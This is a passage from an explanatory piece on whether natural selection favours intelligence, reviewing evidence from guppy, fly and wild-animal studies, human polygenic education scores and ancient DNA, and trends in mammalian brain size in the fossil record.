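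The researchers suggest that males' colour cancelled out any benefit of a larger brain. Large-brained males are more colourful, which *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* attributes to a genetic link between the traits. Bright colours attract females but also make males easier for predators to see. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by comparing large-brained and small-brained males of the same colour.

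### Weighing survival against offspring

A large-brained female is more likely to survive among predators but produces fewer young. Multiplying the two measured effects gives a rough idea of the balance:

(50.2 ÷ 43.6) × 0.81 = 1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93

The first factor is a large-brained female's chance of survival relative to a small-brained female's, and 0.81 represents the 19 per cent fall in offspring. On these figures, a large-brained female leaves about 7 per cent fewer young than a small-brained one, despite surviving better. For the two to leave equal numbers of young, about 54 per cent of large-brained females would have had to survive instead of 50.

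This calculation is only an illustration, because the researchers measured survival in streams with a predator and offspring in a separate experiment, in laboratory tanks without one. Females hiding from a cichlid may breed at a different rate, which could widen or narrow the gap between the lines. The size of the fall is also uncertain. The 2015 paper gives it as about 15 per cent, which changes the answer from 0.93 to 0.98.

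The calculation also ignores the young that females have before they die, and those they would have had after week 20. Suppose instead that the risk from predators stays constant and females breed steadily until a cichlid catches them. Based on the survival figures, large-brained females would then live about 20 per cent longer after the predator arrives. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.81 gives 0.97, and by 0.85 gives 1.02. Whether the net effect is positive or negative therefore depends on which reasonable assumption one makes, and the measurements are too uncertain for us to choose between them.

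Whether a larger brain is an advantage overall also depends on how dangerous the water is, which the researchers partly controlled in this experiment. They replaced a cichlid that hid and barely ate, and gave extra food to another that ate guppies at twice the usual rate, so that it would hunt about as much as the others. Without predators, larger-brained guppies would lose their survival advantage but still have fewer offspring. Kotrschal and colleagues therefore expect smaller brains to do better where predators are few and food is abundant, and larger brains to do better where predators are common and food is patchy.

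The comparison is also between guppies bred for larger brains and guppies bred for smaller ones. Even if the large-brained females did better overall, ordinary guppies, whose brains are between the two in size, might already have the best brain size for their circumstances. Evidence for directional selection would have to show that guppies with larger brains than usual do better than ordinary ones.

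The large-brained fish also had shorter lives. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept 60 fish in separate tanks, with ample food and no predators, until they died. Large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average, about 18 per cent less than the 1,274 days for small-brained fish. The difference appeared in all three pairs of lines and in both sexes. The researchers suspect that a larger brain takes energy away from repairing the body, but they did not investigate the causes of death or measure the fish's energy use.

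A shorter potential lifespan reduces fitness only if fish live long enough to be affected. In the artificial streams, more than half of the guppies were dead 13 weeks after the cichlids arrived. Where predators kill at near that rate, few fish will live long enough for a large brain to shorten their lives.

### Breeding flies that learn

Researchers have selected fruit flies directly for learning ability. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) offered flies two foods to lay eggs on, one made with orange and the other with pineapple, and added quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, to one of them. Several hours later, the flies could choose between the same two foods without quinine. The researchers bred the next generation from the eggs they then laid on the food that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which food had been bitter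 left more offspring. Quinine was not always in the same food, so an inherited dislike of orange or pineapple could not replace learning.

The breeding continued for 51 generations. From about the fifteenth, the selected flies clearly avoided the food that had been bitter earlier. They also did better with foods their ancestors had never encountered. Further tests showed that they learned faster and remembered for longer.

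If learning can improve this much in 15 generations, it is puzzling that wild flies had not already evolved the same ability. *Evolutionary ecology of learning* (Kawecki, 2010) concludes that fruit flies have unused potential for better learning, and suggests that trade-offs with other traits are one reason it goes unused.

In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) found that larvae from the lines that had evolved better learning were worse at competing for food than larvae from unselected lines. Larvae do not choose where to lay eggs, so they were at a disadvantage because of an ability that they would use only as adults, if at all. In the thesis, Mery reports a separate disadvantage that arises when flies use their ability to learn.

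Flies selected for better learning also lived shorter lives. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that this was the strongest side effect they measured. They then tested flies selected for long life, which learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, although the difference disappeared with age. The link is more convincing because it appeared whichever trait the experimenters selected for.

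Flies can also evolve to learn less well when experimenters aren't selecting on learning ability. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that fly populations became worse at learning as they adapted to poor food. The New York Times (2014) described an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced male flies into monogamy. Males normally fight off rivals and seek out females. After a few dozen generations without this competition, they had become worse at learning. That fits Gavrilets and Vose's assumption that competition for mates can favour cognitive ability, though flies have very small brains.

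The size of these trade-offs varies between species. *What are the costs of learning?* describes a parasitic wasp that researchers bred for fast learning. The selected wasps lived as long as unselected ones in good conditions and had as many young. But when the researchers stopped selecting, learning gradually fell back to its original level, which suggests that fast learning had a small disadvantage that the other measurements missed. A disadvantage too small to find in a laboratory can still prevent a trait from spreading if the benefit is also small.

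### Which kinds of change favour learning

An earlier model by Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens predicted that evolution favours learning when conditions change between generations but not within them. In 2009 they tested the theory directly on fruit flies. Their experiment separated two things that people often combine under the word "change": how often the best choice stays the same from one generation to the next, and how reliably a fly's own experience indicates the best choice.

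In the fruit example in the previous section, an animal that had finished learning was always right, but real experience can be misleading. Suppose a bitter taste correctly shows which food to avoid in seven generations out of ten. A fly that learns perfectly will then choose correctly 70 per cent of the time. An inherited preference for orange does better than learning if orange is the right choice in eight generations out of ten, and worse if orange is right in only five. If learning has no other drawbacks, it is an advantage when experience is a more reliable guide than the inherited preference.

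Dunlap and Stephens set these two probabilities separately for different populations and let the flies evolve. As the theory predicts, some kinds of change favoured learning and others selected against it. For learning to evolve, the environment must change and the flies' experience must also be a good guide to the best choice.

They later applied the same method to different kinds of cue. For some populations, a particular smell reliably signalled quinine, but a particular colour did not. After 40 generations, these flies had become better at learning to connect quinine with smells and worse at learning to connect it with colours. Mery and Kawecki's flies did transfer their skill to new foods, but they were still learning which food to avoid when laying eggs. Neither experiment produced anything like a general ability to solve varied problems.

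Learning can also evolve where theory gives it less of a role. Mery reports an experiment in which the same food was the right choice in every generation, but some populations could also learn from quinine which food to avoid. Those populations evolved better learning, even though an inherited preference would eventually have been enough, probably because learning was useful while that preference was still unreliable. The experiment also showed that learning can speed up or slow down the evolution of an inherited preference.

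In all these fly experiments, the researchers decided how much food the larvae had, how reliable the bitter taste was and which eggs would produce the next generation. The results show how learning evolves under those conditions. To predict whether flies in an orchard will evolve to learn better, biologists would need to measure how well a fly's experience there predicts the best place to lay its eggs, and how hard its larvae compete for food.

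## Whether cleverer individuals live longer or leave more offspring

To find out whether selection favours cleverer animals in the wild, biologists have to test individuals and then follow their lives. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed this research. They screened 2,865 papers, leaving out studies of brain size and of specially bred lines, and found 45 studies in which researchers had tested the animals first and measured survival or breeding afterwards. These studies covered 26 species, 16 of them birds.

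The studies tested 211 relationships between a cognitive measure and a measure of fitness, such as how fast a bird learns a colour and how many chicks it fledges. In 149 of them (71 per cent), the result was not statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong more than one time in twenty. Better performers had higher fitness in 48 of the relationships and lower fitness in the other 14.

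### Counting results

If cognition were unrelated to fitness and researchers published every test, about one in twenty of the 211 results, or 10 or 11, would be significant by chance, with roughly as many positive as negative. Madden and colleagues counted 62 significant results, and the positive ones outnumbered the negative ones by more than three to one. Chance alone therefore explains the published results poorly, but researchers do not publish every test.

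Madden and colleagues had planned a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from different studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. After reading the studies in detail and extracting the numbers, they doubted that it would give robust conclusions, so they counted results instead. Their count treats slight and large effects alike. It also records a non-significant result as neutral even if the study was too small to detect a real effect, so the 71 per cent probably includes some real links that researchers missed.

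Larger studies should miss fewer real correlations. If the true correlation between memory and lifespan were 0.2, a study of 30 animals would get a significant result about 18 per cent of the time, and a study of 200 animals about 81 per cent of the time. In the review, however, larger studies were less likely to get a significant result. Madden and colleagues estimate a 50 per cent probability that the chance of a significant result falls by between 36 and 93 per cent for a tenfold increase in sample size. The simplest explanation is that journals and authors tend to publish small studies only when they find an effect, in which case some of the 48 positive results are flukes. Large studies may also differ from small ones in other ways that explain the trend, such as using quicker and cruder tests.

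Another reason for caution is that 43 of the 62 significant relationships were restricted, for example to one sex or to certain conditions. Researchers may have searched their data until they found a subgroup in which the link appeared, or they may have predicted the restriction in advance. Cognition may also really affect fitness only in some animals at some times. Nobody can tell these explanations apart, because none of the 45 studies registered its analysis plan beforehand.

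Sol and colleagues, in the same journal issue, say that negative and null findings are relatively rare, which seems to contradict the review. They were probably thinking of whole studies, whereas Madden and colleagues counted every relationship within each study. A team that tests ten relationships and finds evidence for only one will usually focus its abstract on that one.

### Survival and breeding

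Researchers linked cleverness to survival more often than to reproduction. After allowing for sample size and other differences between the studies, Madden and colleagues estimated that a test involving survival had a 43 per cent chance of a significant result, compared with 9 per cent for a test involving reproduction. Both estimates are rough, with 95 per cent ranges of 18 to 73 per cent for survival and 2 to 25 per cent for reproduction.

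Cleverness may help animals stay alive more than it helps them breed, but the difference could also come from poor measurement of breeding. None of the studies recorded an animal's total contribution to later generations. The best measure was the number of young that reached independence in a single year, which is a weak guide to lifetime success because many of the species breed for several years.

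Longer studies can also change the answer. Sol and colleagues report that male New Zealand robins with better spatial memory raised more young per nesting attempt, but not over the whole season. Among great tits, females that solved a problem laid larger clutches than those that failed, which on its own would suggest that selection favoured problem-solving. But they also deserted their nests more often, so selection on problem-solving was slight or absent.

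Survival is the better measure for some long-lived animals. In female baboons, breeding lifespan accounts for half of the variation in lifetime fitness. But better survival can come with fewer young, as in the large-brained guppies, so survival alone can also mislead.

Even a sound link between intelligence and fitness does not show that a species is becoming cleverer, because the differences in intelligence may not be heritable. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025), in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird*, note that the few studies of wild animals have produced conflicting results on heritability. For example, Australian magpies that did better across a set of cognitive tests reproduced more successfully, but Sol and colleagues report no significant heritable variation in the magpies' learning.

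### Why a trait at its optimum shows no link

A field study can also find no overall trend when stabilising selection keeps a trait near its best level. In the invented example below, a biologist scores 100 birds' memory from 1 to 5 and counts the young each one raises in two environments.

| Memory score | Number of birds | Young per bird if 3 is the best score | Young per bird if 4 is the best score |
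|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

In the first environment, memory matters a great deal, since birds with the middle score raise three times as many young as birds at either extreme. But birds that score above 3 raise 2 young on average, and so do birds that score below 3, so a straight line through the results is flat and the biologist reports no relationship. To see the peak at the middle score, the biologist needs plenty of birds with extreme scores, and only 20 of the 100 have them.

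In the second environment, birds that score above 3 raise 2.8 young on average and birds that score below 3 raise 0.7, so the biologist finds a strong positive link. If the differences are heritable, the average score will rise over the generations. Once it reaches 4, the link disappears again. Field biologists are therefore most likely to see directional selection soon after conditions change, for instance when animals colonise a new place.

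The review's 149 neutral results are compatible with cognition being vital to the animals studied, but they are much harder to reconcile with steady selection for greater cognitive ability.

### Striped mice

The African striped mouse lives in semi-desert in South Africa, where it must survive a dry summer with little food before it can breed. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, gave 143 wild mice a set of tests and recorded how many days each survived between 1 January and 15 July.

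Mice that quickly learned to push open a door and escape from a box to their nest survived longer. Mice also survived longer if they needed fewer attempts to walk round a transparent barrier to reach food, a test of whether an animal can resist going straight for it. Males that were better at switching to a different door, a test of reversal learning, lived longer too. But mice that opened more lids to get food died sooner.

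These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers tested 24 relationships between survival and the mice's performance, alone or in combination with sex, age and weight. They found four significant results, where chance alone would produce about one. All four only just passed the usual threshold, and none would pass the stricter one that statisticians use when a study makes many comparisons. In the escape box, 122 of the 135 mice opened a door on each of their first three attempts, so the result depends on the 13 that did not. The link between survival and the barrier test comes from only 31 mice.

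Something other than cognition may explain the lid result. Rochais and colleagues suggest that bold mice, which may be more willing to open lids in an unfamiliar arena, find more food but face more danger. The test also took place in a field laboratory, away from the nest, and heavier and older mice did better.

No two tests were significantly correlated, whereas mice that did well on one should have tended to do well on the others if general intelligence were what helped them survive. A combined score, built in the same way as the general factor in human intelligence research, captured only 20 per cent of the variation and had no detectable link with survival. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that selection acts on particular abilities, but none to the idea that it acts on general intelligence.

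### Chickadees that hide food

Mountain chickadees, small North American birds, hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and live on them through the winter. A bird that forgets where its food is may starve. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues, in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (2024), tested 227 wild birds using groups of eight feeders that read a tag on each bird's leg. Only one feeder in the group would open for each bird, and the researchers counted how many wrong feeders the bird tried first.

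The birds that made fewer mistakes lived longer. The average lifespan was 2.1 years, and the researchers' statistical model predicts 3.1 years for birds with the best spatial memory and 1.2 for those with the worst. The link held when the researchers used a bird's average score over several years, and when they left out birds that had died in their first winter. Extra food from the feeders cannot explain the difference, because every bird got a seed at the end of every trial, and good and poor performers completed the same number of trials.

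This evidence is stronger than that from the mice, because the researchers tested an ability with an obvious use and followed the birds for years. Other findings support it. In earlier work, the same group found that spatial memory is highly heritable in these birds. Chickadees from places with harsher winters have better spatial memory than those from milder places, and Sol and colleagues report that the difference remains when biologists raise nestlings from both under identical conditions. According to *What's in a mate?*, females also lay more eggs when their mate has a better memory and breeding conditions are good.

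Still, good health could have improved both memory and survival. Welklin and colleagues estimate that the birds with the best memories may produce 14 more offspring than those with the worst, by multiplying two extra years of life by an average clutch of seven eggs. But most eggs do not become breeding adults, and the estimate compares only the two extremes.

The same birds also took a reversal test, in which the feeder that opened for them changed, but their performance had no significant link with lifespan. They live in unpredictable surroundings, where animals with flexible minds should survive better according to the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Yet they seem to benefit from remembering where they stored food, which makes their food supply more predictable. Selection for that ability could continue for a long time without producing an animal good at solving unfamiliar problems.

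### Pheasants that learned slowly

A study of pheasants gave a more awkward result. For *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden, Langley and colleagues raised chicks from hatching, so that every bird had the same upbringing, and released them at ten weeks old on a farm in Devon, south-west England. Before release, the chicks learned which covered wells held a mealworm. The clue was the wells' position in 2014 and the colour of their borders in 2015. The researchers then swapped the rewarded and empty wells and measured how quickly each chick adjusted.

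Sixty days after release, 76 of the 154 birds in the analysis were alive and the rest were dead. The survivors had been about 30 per cent slower to adjust to the swap. Learning the original clue quickly went with better survival among heavy birds but worse survival among light ones.

The pheasant researchers considered three explanations for the advantage of slow adjusters. First, birds that are slow to unlearn might be better at learning initially, but the data showed no such trade-off. Second, fast adjusters might be bolder and wander into danger. They did explore more as chicks, but exploration did not predict survival. Third, inflexibility itself may have been useful. The farm had feeders full of grain, so a bird that stuck to one would eat well, learn where to hide nearby and meet fewer foxes. This explanation fits the models in which learning is useful only if conditions change, because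 what a bird learned first stayed correct. But it lacks direct support, because among the birds that the researchers could track, fast adjusters did not visit more feeders than slow ones.

When the researchers analysed the two years separately, the effect was similar in size in both but statistically significant only in the first. They scored each chick by its improvement between its first 15 choices and its last 15, so a chick that learned almost at once could get a low score. The finding is a good reason to doubt that flexibility always helps, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

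Tests like these are also very noisy. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports a repeatability of between 0.04 and 0.26 for pheasants' performance across related versions of a task, where 1 would mean that every bird performed consistently. With scores that unreliable, a true correlation of 0.5 between ability and fitness would appear in the data as only about 0.10 to 0.25. Much larger studies might find links that existing ones have missed.

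### Genes linked to education in modern populations

Researchers who study humans have far larger samples and much better family records. But they usually don't have intelligence test scores for everyone, so many use a polygenic score for education instead. This score adds up a person's genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with years of schooling in a large sample of other people.

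In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Kong, Frigge and colleagues calculated this score for 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the effect was stronger in women. It remained after the researchers accounted for how much education people had received, so time spent at university cannot fully explain it. Kong and colleagues attribute the smaller families mainly to people having children later.

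Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or 0.03 per 30-year generation. This is the same rate as in the earlier breeder's equation example, but in the opposite direction. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic component could be declining two or three times as fast.

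ZME Science quotes Kari Stefansson, one of the researchers, as saying that Icelanders' education levels had been rising for decades despite the selection, because society controls the education system. Over a few generations, better schools can easily outweigh a genetic change of this size.

The pattern in Iceland also appears in Britain. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) used UK Biobank, a large research database of British volunteers, and found a negative genetic correlation between education and the number of children people have over their lives. This means that genetic variants that go with more education also tend to go with fewer children.

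The pattern is less uniform for actual schooling than for genes. In the Estonian data and in records from several Nordic countries, education and number of children were related in opposite directions in men and women. In a long-running study in Wisconsin, more educated people of both sexes had fewer children, but a genetic disposition towards education reduced the number only in men. In Iceland, this genetic effect was stronger in women. These differences suggest that selection on these variants depends on when people marry, who can combine work with children, and other social arrangements that can change within a lifetime.

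If researchers had measured only survival, as in the mouse, chickadee and pheasant studies, they would probably have reached the opposite conclusion, because more intelligent people tend to live longer.

### Selection over the past 10,000 years

Ancient DNA covers a much longer period. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the geneticist David Reich's laboratory, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and from 6,438 modern people. The Broad Institute reports that 10,016 of the ancient samples were new.

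A genetic variant can become more common because selection favours it or because people who carry it migrate into a region. The researchers therefore first predicted how common each variant should be from how closely the individuals were related. They then tested whether knowing when people had lived improved the prediction. They took a steady rise across times and places, beyond what ancestry could explain, as evidence of directional selection. They found 479 places in the genome where they judged such selection more than 99 per cent likely.

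They also calculated polygenic scores for the ancient people. Over the past 10,000 years, some of these scores changed by about one present-day standard deviation, and the scores that predict cognitive performance today rose. This is the best evidence in humans for a lasting rise in anything connected with intelligence. If the change was about one standard deviation, it averaged 0.001 standard deviations per decade, a tenth as fast as the education score fell in twentieth-century Iceland. The comparison is rough because the scores differ, but it shows how quickly a lasting reversal could undo a long, slow rise.

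Another result in the same study makes the rise harder to interpret. Akbari and colleagues tested whether strongly selected variants contribute more to different kinds of trait than comparable variants do. For blood, immune and inflammatory traits, they contribute 5.7 times as much. The ratio was 1.2 for behavioural traits and 1.0 for mental and psychiatric ones, and neither was clearly different from 1. This is compatible with the rise, because a score can rise if many variants each shift slightly in the same direction. But disease seems to have been a much clearer target of selection than behaviour.

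A variant's present effect does not show why it spread. Akbari and colleagues found that the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, rose from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in the past 4,000 years. Selection presumably favoured it for some other effect, perhaps protection against an infection. A variant that goes with higher test scores today could likewise have spread because of its effect on immunity or metabolism. Akbari and colleagues warn that researchers measured the effects behind the scores in industrialised societies, and that it is unclear how these relate to what was useful in the past. Dutchen (2026), in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, makes the same point about individual genes.

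### What a genetic score can support

A score for education measures intelligence only indirectly. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* puts the genetic correlation between education and general cognitive ability above 0.70, high enough to make education a useful stand-in. But at a correlation of 0.70, about half of the genetic variation in education is unrelated to cognitive ability. Persistence, health and willingness to sit in a classroom also affect how long people stay at school, so the fall in Iceland could reflect selection against any of these.

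The scores are also less accurate outside the population in which researchers built them. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with others that do, and these combinations differ between populations. Schools and living conditions differ too. Within Europe the loss of accuracy can be small. *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary* reports that the variants predict education there as well as in an English sample, or only slightly less well. The loss is usually much larger between populations with more distant ancestry. The same problem applies to people who lived 8,000 years ago, before there were any schools.

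For these reasons, the scores cannot be used to rank living groups by intelligence. A difference between two groups' average scores may arise because the score works less well in one of them, and it does not measure the effects of their different surroundings. The ancient-DNA study tested for change over time within one part of the world and did not compare living groups. Reich, quoted in The Debrief, asks whether similar patterns will turn up in East Asia, East Africa or the Americas.

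## Brain size in the fossil record and across living species

The ancient-DNA study covered the past 18,000 years, too short a time to test whether lineages tend to become more intelligent. For that, researchers need fossils, and the best clue to intelligence that fossils preserve is brain size. The brain rots, but in mammals it nearly fills the braincase, so researchers can estimate its volume by casting or scanning the cavity.

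### Relative brain size

Big animals have big brains partly because they have big bodies. To allow for this, the psychologist Harry Jerison compared each animal's brain with the brain he would expect in a mammal of the same weight. His encephalisation quotient, or EQ, is:

EQ = brain / (0.12 × body^(2/3))

Both weights are in grams, and an average mammal has an EQ of about 1. A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain weight of 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3) = 194 grams and an actual one of about 1,350 grams, which gives an EQ of 7.0. A 45-kilogram chimpanzee has an expected brain weight of 152 grams and an actual one of about 400 grams, so its EQ is 2.6.

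The quotient changes with body weight. If the same person weighed 100 kilograms, their EQ would fall to 5.2 with no loss of intelligence. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,311 living and 107 extinct species and found that over evolution, too, changes in body size often explained shifts in a group's relative brain size. Many of these shifts occurred when a lineage took up a new way of moving, such as flying or swimming.

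A polar bear and a California sea lion have similar body weights, but the bear's brain is twice as large. On Jerison's measure, the bear looks much more intelligent. Yet the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions associated with higher cognition, relative to the regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions. Relative brain size can therefore be a poor guide even to the make-up of the brain. We don't know which animal is more intelligent, because nobody has tested polar bears' cognition thoroughly.

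Jerison's formula also assumes that doubling an animal's weight always raises its expected brain weight by 59 per cent. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested this on 1,504 species and found that the proportional increase gets smaller as mammals get bigger, and is about 44 per cent less in the largest mammals than in the smallest. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found the same pattern almost everywhere in data on 4,679 species from seven classes of animal. A formula that leaves out this pattern predicts too large a brain for very large animals, and so makes them look less brainy than they are.

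The two teams disagree about how to correct for this. Smaers and colleagues fitted 30 straight lines to different groups of mammals, on logarithmic scales. In their results, doubling body size goes with a brain 17 per cent larger among great apes and 114 per cent larger among hominins, the group that contains humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Venditti and colleagues argue that differences in slope between groups mostly come from fitting straight lines to a curve, and their single curve fits the data better than a separate line for each order of mammals. The great ape line also rests on only 7 species, and the hominin line on 11. The disagreement matters because a species' relative brain size is its distance from the fitted line or curve.

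Relative brain size is harder to measure in fossils because researchers have to estimate an extinct animal's weight from its bones. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, showed that earlier studies had used inconsistent methods to estimate whales' body size before and after about 34 million years ago. This created a spurious rapid rise in relative brain size at that date, which many researchers had accepted as real.

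### How an average can rise without a push

Suppose the average mammal today has a larger brain for its body size than the average mammal 100 million years ago. Larger brains may have been an advantage in most lineages, which would make this a driven trend. But the average can also rise in a passive trend, in which lineages spread out from a lower limit on brain size and increases are no more likely than decreases.

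The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this argument about complexity in his 1996 book *Full House*. Life began close to the simplest form that can survive, so there was room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. Gould compared it to a drunk who staggers at random between a wall and a gutter. He will end up in the gutter even if he never favours that direction, because the wall stops him from going the other way.

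The invented example below applies this to brains. Sixteen lineages start at size 1, the smallest brain that works. At each step, half the lineages at each size go up by one and the other half go down by one, except at size 1, where the other half stay the same because they cannot go any lower.

| Step | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
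| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 |

After four steps, the most common brain size is still 1, but the average has more than doubled and the largest brain is five times the original size, even though large brains were never an advantage. Descendants of the size-5 lineage might well see steady progress in their history, because every step in their own ancestry was an increase.

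In 1994 the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea set out ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart. One is to check whether the minimum rises. In a passive trend, some species stay near the lower limit, as in the table, while in a driven trend the smallest values tend to rise along with the rest. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants and count increases and decreases. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, explains that this works only if the ancestor is well above the limit, because the descendants of a species at the limit will very likely exceed it whether the trend is passive or driven.

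McShea's subclade test examines a smaller group whose members are all far from the limit. If the trend is passive, the members should be spread about evenly above and below their group's average, but if it is driven, their distribution should be skewed in the same direction as the larger group's. A trend can also be partly passive and partly driven, and *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang 2001) presents a method for measuring the two parts. The answer may also depend on scale. *Evolutionary Trends* points out that a trend can be passive in a large group but driven within its lineages.

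We can know that a trend is driven without knowing its cause. Average brain size might increase because cleverer animals leave more offspring, because brain size is genetically linked to something else that selection favours, or because small-brained species die out more often.

### Which mammals show a trend

Mammals as a whole do badly on the minimum test, because the top of their EQ range has risen greatly while the bottom has hardly changed. According to a review of the brain protein *Necdin*, mammals from the age of dinosaurs had an EQ of about 0.25, and humans have an EQ above 7. Opossums today have an EQ of about 0.2.

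Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals but is associated with sociality*, tested whether mammal species that appeared more recently had larger brains for their body size, using 511 living and fossil species. All the species together showed a clear increase, but when Shultz and Dunbar analysed the groups separately, they found a trend in four of the six. They also noted that Jerison's original data, which had convinced many biologists that mammals' brains generally grow over evolutionary time, mainly showed brain sizes becoming more varied.

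Venditti and colleagues estimated how much relative brain size had changed along each branch of the mammal family tree, then added up the changes between the root and each species. If increases and decreases were equally common, species that had changed a lot would be as likely to have relatively small brains as relatively large ones. In a driven trend, the species that had changed the most should have the largest brains relative to body size. The researchers found this pattern in only three orders. It was strongest in primates, where brain size increased on more than 80 per cent of branches and body size on fewer than 65 per cent.

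| Group | Shultz and Dunbar | Venditti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | Increase | Increase |
| Carnivores | Increase, a fifth as fast as in primates | Increase |
| Rodents | Not tested | Increase |
| Whales and dolphins | Increase | No trend (grouped with even-toed hoofed mammals) |
| Horses, rhinos and tapirs | Increase | No trend |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals | No clear trend | No trend |
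| Insectivores | No clear trend | No trend |

The studies differ over whales and horses, perhaps because they grouped species and adjusted for body size differently. Shultz and Dunbar had only four fossil species of insectivore, too few to rule out a trend in that group. But both studies reject a general trend across mammals and find trends in primates and carnivores. The carnivores and rodents are better evidence for the general claim than the primates, because we would be interested in our own order whatever had happened to the others.

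The trend varies even within these groups. Among carnivores, Shultz and Dunbar found an increase in the branch that includes dogs, bears and seals but no clear one in the branch that includes cats and hyenas. They suggest that sociability explains such differences, since brains grew fastest in the mammal groups where many living species form stable social groups. The correlation was 0.92, but it is based on six groups, and they inferred the habits of extinct species from those of living ones. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats* found the opposite pattern, with solitary mole-rats tending to have a relatively larger neocortex than social ones.

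Mammals with large brains for their body size also evolved them in different ways. According to Smaers and colleagues, elephants became much bigger, and their brains grew even faster than their bodies. In early toothed whales, both body and brain shrank, but the body shrank more. In dolphins and hominins, brains grew while bodies became smaller. Such different changes in body size would be surprising if one general pressure for intelligence had produced all these large brains.

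### After the end-Cretaceous extinction

An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out the dinosaurs, except for birds, and allowed mammals to diversify. Drake thought that mass extinctions like this one sped up the evolution of larger brains. Until recently, researchers had hardly any well-preserved mammal skulls from the first 10 million years after the impact with which to test this.

Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), scanned newly discovered skulls from New Mexico and Colorado along with other fossils. They compared mammals from before the extinction with those from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago) and the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago). Brains grew in the Paleocene, but bodies grew faster, so brain size relative to body size fell after the extinction.

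For example, if a 1-kilogram mammal with a 6-gram brain evolves into a 10-kilogram mammal with a 20-gram brain, its brain more than triples in mass. But the brain mass expected under Jerison's formula rises from 12 to 56 grams, so the EQ falls from 0.50 to 0.36. Bertrand and colleagues found no marked relative growth in the parts of the brain that handle smell and control eye movements. They conclude that most of the growth was in regions that control a larger body.

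Relative brain size then rose in the Eocene, separately in several lineages, including early primates, rodents, carnivores and hoofed mammals. The neocortex and a region involved in eye movements both expanded. Bertrand and colleagues think the surviving mammals first evolved larger bodies to fill the roles dinosaurs had left empty, and that bigger brains became useful once ecosystems had filled up and competition was fiercer. The order of events fits this account, but the skulls can't show how hard animals were competing.

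Smaers and colleagues had inferred that relative brain size increased soon after the extinction, but they worked back from other species without Paleocene fossils, so the new skulls are better evidence. The skulls also count against Drake's suggestion. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) reports the team's view that large brains would probably have been a handicap in the upheaval after the impact, because they use so much energy. However, the archaic groups with smaller brains eventually died out while the larger-brained modern orders survived, although the two also differed in their senses and in many other ways.

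### Hominin brains

Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size changed 23 times as fast on the branch leading to humans as on a typical branch of the mammal family tree. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres some seven million years ago, and the average in our species reached 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age.

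Hominin brains could have grown gradually within each species, or stayed the same size for long periods and jumped when new species appeared. Small-brained species could also have died out, leaving the larger-brained ones. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested these possibilities with 285 fossil skulls. They compared later and earlier skulls of the same species separately from later and earlier species, two comparisons that previous studies had often mixed.

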